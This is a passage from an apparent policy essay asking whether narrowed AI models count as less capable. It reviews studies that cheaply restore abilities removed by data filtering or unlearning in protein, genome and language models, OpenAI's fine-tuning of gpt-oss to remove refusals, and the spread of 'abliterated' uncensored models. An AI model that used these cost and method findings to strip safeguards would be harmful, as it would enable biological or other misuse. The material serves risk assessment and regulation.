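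Recovery was nearly complete on average but uneven. After 5,000 steps, the retrained models' correlation on the worst of the 45 laboratory datasets was still up to 0.136 below the unfiltered model's, which is about the average loss from filtering in the largest model. Retraining also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. The study trained each model only once and tested one model design and one form of attack. The researchers think more efficient attacks may exist. The study did not test whether a model could help anyone do harm.

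### Fifty dollars for a filtered language model

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of the retraining attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered language models. They assumed that the reported 17 hours on two H200 processors covered all four runs, so a single run that changes every weight would take about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 per processor-hour. If the 17 hours were for one run, the cost would be $170, which would not change the conclusion much.

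The $50 estimate depends on having suitable training text ready. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have such text or know how to fine-tune a language model. They also describe the attack as enough to reverse the safeguard, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models were still partly resistant when it ended. A complete recovery with the same settings would therefore cost more than $50, though a better-tuned attack might cost less.

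Restoring unlearned models costs even less. At $4 an hour, the 20-minute run that undid RMU in Zephyr would cost about $1.33, and it needed no specialist data.

### A genome model with no unfiltered twin

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has versions with up to 40 billion weights. Its developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on genomes from 110 human-infecting viruses. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on genomes from viruses that infect bacteria.

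They measured perplexity, on which a model that guessed evenly among the four letters of DNA would score 4. The table gives median scores.

| Genomes tested | Original model | Control | Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 110 used in fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.73 | 2.16 |
| 12 held out | 3.83 | 3.73 | 3.55 |

The large improvement was on genomes the model had just trained on, so much of it may be memorization. On the held-out genomes, the advantage over the control was not statistically significant. The original model's score may also be a poor baseline, because Black and colleagues saved compute by shortening the stretch of DNA the model reads at once from a million letters to about 4,000, and they suspect this damaged the model.

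A test on a virus that none of the models had trained on gave slightly better evidence. The models had to distinguish mutations that have a particular effect from those that don't, and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and the other two did no better than chance. An existing tool built for the task scored 0.8.

Black and colleagues had no copy of Evo 2 trained on the excluded genomes, so we can't tell how much of the lost ability came back. If an unfiltered Evo 2 had scored 3.5 on the held-out viruses, 3.55 would be almost full recovery. If it had scored 2.5, most of the gap would remain. (The 3.5 and 2.5 are invented.) The bacterial-virus control can show whether the choice of fine-tuning data mattered, but not how an unfiltered model would have scored.

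*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports a second test on the same version of Evo 2. After 50 steps, or 0.72 H100-hours, the model predicted close relatives of its training viruses as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. That would cost about $3 at the rate Maiwald and colleagues used. Recovery was much harder for more distant relatives. In one case, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20 per cent, but not to the level for harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

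A longer run of 28.9 H100-hours, or about $116, raised the correlation between Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164. Wei and colleagues note that this is close to the score of ESM-2, which Meta trained without removing viruses. But ESM-2 is a weak substitute for an unfiltered Evo 2, because it reads proteins rather than DNA and had different training data. It also does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models, according to Maiwald and colleagues. A similar score therefore doesn't show that Evo 2 regained everything it lost to the filter. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and say that the model's abilities are not readily exploitable for harm.

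Evo 2 also showed signs of holding some relevant information before fine-tuning. A linear probe trained on its internal states reached a correlation of 0.159 with the laboratory measurements. The same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model of similar size that was not trained on DNA sequences, did about two-thirds as well, so much of the score probably came from the labelled examples used to train the probe. The remaining third may reflect general knowledge of DNA that also applies to viruses, and filtering out viral data would not remove that knowledge.

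### Developers test the worst case

A developer can also attack its own model before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of its open-weight model family gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could collect specialist data and do a great deal of further training.

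The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. The released model had scored zero on one set of long questions about biological risks because it always refused, so that score was a poor measure of its knowledge. After further training, it passed the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. OpenAI attributes most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing.

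The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded the model had not reached its "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

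Training for cybersecurity raised scores on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The team attributed most failures to poor time management, trouble with tools and stopping too early, rather than to missing security knowledge. The original model had never refused these tasks, so refusals had not been lowering its scores.

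Wallace and colleagues also reported on a mild form of filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in the pretraining of gpt-oss, but not of o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores. After the same training to stop refusing, the two models performed about equally well in biology. Halving the data therefore had no clear effect, although the comparison was not between filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

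Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's ability because their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that more pretraining on the filtered documents might have recovered more of it. They didn't fine-tune the other open models they compared it with, so those models' worst cases are probably worse than their scores suggest, and the comparison probably overstates how dangerous the model is relative to them.

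*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model, to its authors' knowledge, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Inkling, a general model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, is a later example. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and did a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company planned a more gradual release for its next model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the model would at first be available only through the company's own service, and that the weights would follow about a week later, after outside safety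 tests.

Both companies based their decisions largely on comparisons with models already available. This is reasonable for judging one release, but the standard gets weaker as each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Fine-tuning is only one way to alter a released model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that worst-case fine-tuning tests are necessary before release, and that developers should also consider pruning, quantization, distillation and merging.

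### Data, skill and ready-made copies

The dollar figures for recovery cover only the compute for a successful run. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. In other fields, this may be the largest cost. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would probably have.

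The protein study gives some reason to think that controlling data could work better than filtering alone. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the models with 650 million weights got worse mainly on those families. The models seemed to need data on a family to do well on it, which fits the weak transfer to distant relatives that Wei and colleagues saw in Evo 2. Someone without the right data might therefore gain little from cheap compute. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it when the data are public and the weights are open.

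Skilled labour can cost far more than compute. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer charges $100 an hour and needs two eight-hour days to prepare the data, get the training code working and find a good learning rate. The labour would cost $1,600, about 20 times the $79 cost of the most expensive run on the protein models. Ten failed runs at $79 each would add $790. GovAI lists help from language models as a way for people to remove safeguards from open biological models, so the labour cost may be falling.

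For many changes, only the first person needs the skill, because others can download the result. The best-known example is "abliteration", which alters a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. Removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but it had become much easier in the months before that.

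*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reported an earlier count of 8,608 repositories of models modified to weaken their safety training. It tested 20 of the modified models, which complied with unsafe requests substantially more often than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2 per cent on average. The two counts can't be used to show a trend, because the earlier one covers every kind of safety modification and the later one covers only abliteration. Listings on such sites can also include several versions of the same model, such as different levels of quantization.

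These counts are evidence that people routinely undo refusal training and share the results, but refusal is much simpler to reverse than the loss of a skill. Neither count covers specialized products, such as translation tools, that someone has turned back into general models. There may be few of these, since anyone who wants a general model can usually download one for free.

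## Whether a narrowed derivative is a less capable system

The translation tool that turns "What is 17 times 24?" into Spanish does less than the general model it came from. Calling it a less capable system goes a step further and has practical consequences, since a company might then skip some safety tests or publish weights it would otherwise keep private. The results so far suggest an argument against taking that step:

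1. A system's capability includes whatever its holder can draw out of it at a cost the holder can afford.
2. Fine-tuning, light compression and unlearning often leave abilities that someone can recover at small cost.
3. So assessors should treat a model narrowed in these ways as nearly as capable as its parent.

The argument is strong when someone has the model's weights, but much weaker when they are a customer of a hosted service. It also requires a way to distinguish abilities retained from the parent model from those any similar model could learn quickly.

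### What counts as a capability

Researchers' definitions of capability can lead to odd conclusions about narrowed models. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average score over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even after small rewordings. The capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal states as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

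Unlearned models don't fit this scheme well. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr regained most of its hazardous biology knowledge only with further training, which suggests the knowledge was "absent". But that training used general web text, which is very unlikely to have taught it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts instead from the probability that a model solves a task within a computing budget. Some tasks have a probability so close to zero that they are out of reach, some are above a threshold for reliable success, and the rest lie in between. For tasks in between, one way to spend a budget is to try again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

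1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' pruned Qwen model nearly matched the original when both had ten attempts.

Both definitions take the weights as given. The argument above also lets the holder change them, so that

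capability = highest score that a person with a given kind of access can reach within a given budget

If a system's capability is measured as the score it can reach within a given budget, a budget of zero gives its score in ordinary use. Every system is equally capable with an unlimited budget, because its holder could discard the weights and pretrain a better model. Whether a narrowed derivative is less capable therefore depends almost entirely on which budget counts as affordable.

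European regulators have written down one such budget, though for a different purpose, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models. It defines the non-state outside attackers who might steal a model's weights as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. Anyone who plans for such attackers should also plan for recovery runs that cost less than $100.

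### A system that nobody can retrain

Customers of a hosted service can't retrain the model, so abilities that only retraining would restore add little to the risk of accidents. If the concern is that a translation tool will do something harmful while translating, abilities that never appear in use matter very little.

Even so, customers can sometimes recover an ability without training. For example, worked biology examples restored much of what Zephyr had unlearned with ELM. Access can also change when a provider starts selling fine-tuning or publishes the weights, or when someone steals them.

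Developers can also restore abilities by accident. Rounding weights to 4 bits, a routine way to cut running costs, can undo unlearning, and Ghita and colleagues' pruned finance model regained some general knowledge while learning to reason about headlines. So a claim like "this service can't do arithmetic" may be true of one version of a product, but the provider has to retest it after every change.

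### How often abilities are cheap to recover

Evidence for easy recovery is strongest for unlearned models, such as Deeb and Roger's, which regained at least 88 per cent of the original's accuracy on held-out facts. The evidence for ordinary specialization is less direct. Jain and colleagues worked with very small models, and Abro and Tahir needed the parent's weights to restore a specialist model's lost maths ability. Nobody has measured how much faster a commercial specialist model relearns general skills than a control does, without using the parent model.

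Some narrowed models, however, need a lot of training to regain lost abilities. Rebuilding the pruned Minitron took 94 billion tokens, Lee and colleagues' freshly initialized students relearned Korean about as slowly as their control, and a filtered Wikipedia model needed seven times as many biology tokens as one treated with RMU to catch up. Some unlearning methods, such as Singh and colleagues' JensUn, may also have lasting effects.

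Most of these exceptions require a lot of compute from the developer. Pruning itself requires little, but nobody has shown that it removes off-task abilities, and a developer who needs the specialty intact may have to do recovery training. A company that narrows a model in the usual way, with a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate, should expect it to keep much of the parent model's ability.

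### When cheap recovery proves too much

The argument's conclusion is hard to accept for filtered models. Maiwald and colleagues restored the viral abilities of their largest protein model, which had never trained on viral proteins, for $47 to $79. If cheap recovery alone makes a model nearly as capable as its parent, then a model that never learned a subject is nearly as capable as one that did. By the same reasoning, any competent model would already have every skill that is easy to teach.

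A control model helps separate three quantities that are all called "capability". Suppose, with invented figures, that $100 of retraining brings the translation tool to 80 per cent on grade-school maths, while the same $100 brings a model pretrained without arithmetic to 30 per cent. Suppose also that the tool's parent, which anyone can download, already scores 83 per cent.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
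|---|---|---|
| What can the holder now do? | 80 | 80 |
| How much did narrowing leave in the weights? | 80 − 30 | 50 |
| How much does the tool add to what the holder could do anyway? | 80 − 83 | nothing |

Most disputes about whether a derivative is really less capable seem to be about which row of the table matters. A researcher judging an unlearning method needs the 50, a company deciding whether to publish the tool cares more about the last row, and a security team estimating what an intruder could do with stolen weights needs the 80.

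The control comparison matters for misuse because it indicates what data the holder of a model needs to teach it the missing ability. What a filtered model learned in pretraining does not otherwise affect whether it is dangerous if anyone can teach it for $79. Unlearned models can recover from ordinary text, whereas filtered ones need text on the forbidden subject. That text is easy to get for viral proteins, whose sequences are public, and much harder to get for a laboratory technique that few people have written down. Maiwald and colleagues draw a similar distinction, calling filtering moderately effective at lowering performance but not durable against someone with modest computing and the relevant data.

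The last row of the table is limited too, since its entry is "nothing" only because the parent is public. If a company keeps its general model private and publishes a narrowed version, outsiders may be able to reach the general abilities only through the derivative, and restoring them could then add a great deal. Wrongly calling a derivative less capable does the most harm in this case.

A restored model can also outscore its parent. Abro and Tahir averaged the medical model with its parent, and the result beat the parent on medical questions and came close to it in maths. A higher medical exam score poses no hazard, but the same thing could happen with a model specialised in finding software flaws. Assessors should therefore test the specialty and the restored general skills together, because a restored specialist may be more useful for some purposes than its parent.

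After these corrections, a more defensible conclusion is that a derivative should keep its parent's assessment until someone shows that the lost abilities are hard to recover with a stated kind of access. The burden of proof then falls on the developer, who can run the tests most easily. This will sometimes lead to unnecessary testing of harmless tools, which seems acceptable when the parent has dangerous abilities and wasteful when it doesn't.

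### Who could recover what

The table applies this to four kinds of access. "Yes" means that the derivative can safely be described as "less capable" when someone has that access, and "no" means that there is a known or likely cheap way around the narrowing.

| Narrowing method | User with a text box | Fine-tuning customer | Holder of the weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Only if prompt attacks fail | No | No | No |
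| Separate adapter | Only if prompt attacks fail | Unproven | No, can detach it | No |
| Short fine-tuning, or a merged adapter | Only if prompt attacks fail | No | No | No |
| Unlearning | Only if prompt attacks fail | No | No, with few exceptions | No |
| Rounding or light pruning | No, little is lost | No | No | No |
| Deep pruning | Yes, for abilities tested | Unproven | Unproven | No |
| Distillation into fresh weights | Yes, if the teacher lacks the ability too | Probably | Probably | No |
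| Data filtering | Yes, unless the prompt supplies the material | Only if the missing data are scarce | Only if the missing data are scarce | No |

Every entry in the developer's column is "no" because the developer still has the parent model or the data it filtered out. When a developer calls its derivative less capable, the claim is about what other people can do with it.

The fine-tuning column involves some guesswork, because most of the retraining experiments used direct access to the weights. A hosting company can limit the number of training steps and screen the training text. Screening for dangerous text might not help much, because training on grade-school maths restored one RMU model's hazardous biology knowledge. Limiting the amount of training would be more useful against derivatives that need a lot of it to regain their abilities.

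The entry for fresh weights is "probably" because the evidence comes from students with at most about 300 million weights. The entry for deep pruning is "unproven" because Martin and colleagues' pruned translator has not been tested off-task. Testing its arithmetic before and after brief retraining would take little compute and would settle the question for at least that model.

### General models as bounded services

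Drexler's bounded services were meant to make advanced AI easier to manage because each did a limited job. Whether a narrowed derivative qualifies as one depends on where the bound comes from. In a section heading of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler wrote that the services model "abstracts functionality from implementation". A service is defined by what it does for its user, regardless of how it works inside. By that test the translation tool is a translation service, whatever it could do after an hour of retraining.

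Critics have concentrated on how the services would be built. The forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for Comprehensive AI Services), written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models. Its author had understood the report to mean that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task, with as little compute as the task allowed. That is very wasteful once good performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It makes more sense to train one general model and adapt it to each job with little further compute. General intelligence then lies partly in a single model's ability to transfer what it has learned, whereas Drexler used the term for the whole collection of services.

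The post's author regards this as an update to Drexler's model and thinks the core of that model may still hold. One commenter disagreed sharply, arguing that copies of GPT-4 share the same memories and much the same values, and that a few large laboratories with a few large models look nothing like a modular economy of tools. The author replied that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with its copies and was "just a bounded service". Another commenter thought foundation models probably invalidate the most important parts of Drexler's model, but liked the idea that a model with broad knowledge can have narrow responsibilities.

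That exchange is mainly about whether many copies of a model would act as one agent. Recovery raises a different problem, because a model that never plots can still have abilities its operator doesn't know about. Derivatives of one parent are also likely to share those abilities. A thousand specialized tools built on Llama could look like separate services, but a recovery method that works on one might restore the same abilities in most of them. Tang and colleagues' repair generator already does something like this for new specialists, though it also needs the original model.

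Drexler later revisited his framework in light of large language models and said that much of it carries over to foundation models. He still presented general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. This is consistent with a general model inside each service, provided that something other than a lack of knowledge keeps the service within bounds. The operator of a hosted translator can set those bounds by controlling what the tool receives, what it may act on and when it stops. Once the weights are published, nobody can enforce those limits, and the only remaining bound is the difficulty of recovering the model's general abilities. So Drexler's picture fits hosted derivatives fairly well, but mostly because of the hosting and much less because of the narrowing.

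### What European rules treat as a new model

Regulators face a similar question. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* explain when a changed model counts as a new one.

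The European Commission, in its online answers to common questions, treats every version descended from one large pretraining run by the same provider as the same model. A developer therefore generally can't escape its duties by fine-tuning its own general model into a translator. This rule is consistent with the argument against calling derivatives less capable, but the Commission chose it for legal certainty, because it found no good boundary between important and unimportant changes. One side effect is that a newly branded derivative of a model already on the market before 2 August 2025 may share that model's extended August 2027 deadline for complying.

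A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. At the rates Maiwald and colleagues used, that much computing would cost about $110,000 and $11 million, respectively.

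Restoring an ability usually takes far less retraining than that. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered model on 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion used in its pretraining. Reaching a third of the pretraining total would have taken about 600 times as many. The gap may widen as models grow, because Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed far less retraining, as a share of their pretraining, than their smaller ones. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, which is true for a fixed amount of data.

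The compute test can even flag the removal of an ability and miss its restoration. Suppose a company downloads a general model and thoroughly removes an ability by unlearning the material and distilling the result into fresh weights. This takes about as much compute as the original pretraining, so it crosses the threshold. A $50 run that restores an ability in another model does not. The Commission had a sensible reason for choosing compute, since a modifier can usually measure it before starting work, but compute tracks the effort that went into a change better than its effect.

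How strictly regulators will apply the test is unclear. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the compute. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as using the one-third figure to create a presumption, while leaving the significance of a change to case-by-case judgment. On that reading, the Commission could still act against a small modification with large effects. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

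A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties. Separately, modifying a high-risk AI system, meaning a product built around a model, can also shift a provider's responsibilities to the modifier, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

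The Commission makes an exception for models that pass the usual compute threshold for generality but can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Its examples are models that developers trained specifically for those tasks. A translation model made by narrowing a general model might also qualify, but the examples don't settle whether an ability counts if a little retraining would restore it.

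In distillation, the compute used to generate private synthetic training data counts towards the student's total, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. A student can therefore fall below a threshold and still have much of the knowledge of a teacher trained with far more compute.

The European Commission comes closest to the argument about recoverable abilities when it discusses safeguards. A provider can contest a systemic-risk classification by showing that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, but not by citing safety measures. In the Commission's view, a model still presents systemic risk even if mitigations make that risk acceptable. Refusal training clearly counts as a mitigation, and unlearning probably does. Data filtering is harder to place because it prevents an ability from forming, and the Commission lists data curation among the information a provider may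 submit when contesting a classification.

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a law of May 2026 amended the Act, mainly by postponing rules for high-risk systems. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. By October, the Commission had not yet asked for formal technical standards for these models and instead pointed developers to the voluntary code. The Commission's online answers still gave the one-third threshold in April 2026.

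According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. Until then, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office had worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expected to use its formal powers only when those discussions fell short.

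### How developers test altered versions

Companies that sign the Code agree to write a safety framework, a commitment about which risks they test for and what results they will accept. The Code's definitions largely reflect the idea that capability includes what someone can draw out of a model. In risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. "Model elicitation" means technical work to enhance a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range that people could probably attain. The list of risk sources includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails".

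The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with the practice of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The standard requires signatories to use elicitation methods that match both the expected use of the model and the abilities of people who might misuse it. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time per question. Fine-tuning matters most for derivatives, since a thorough search for prompts can miss abilities that brief retraining reveals.

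The Code lets a developer classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed assessment if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. This benchmark condition is a weak point. A narrowed derivative of a dangerous parent could meet it easily, because a model can score the same whether an ability was suppressed or never learned. The developer must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty and know of no difference that would foreseeably increase the risk. An honest developer who knew that its model descended from a more dangerous one would have trouble meeting that last condition without a retraining test.

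Published tests of altered versions, such as OpenAI's on gpt-oss-120b and Thinking Machines Lab's on Inkling, have mostly concerned general models. An equivalent test of a narrowed product would retrain it on general text and on the missing subject, give a control the same training, and report the cost of each run. If the product and the control were equally slow to learn, the developer would have good evidence that its narrowing had worked.
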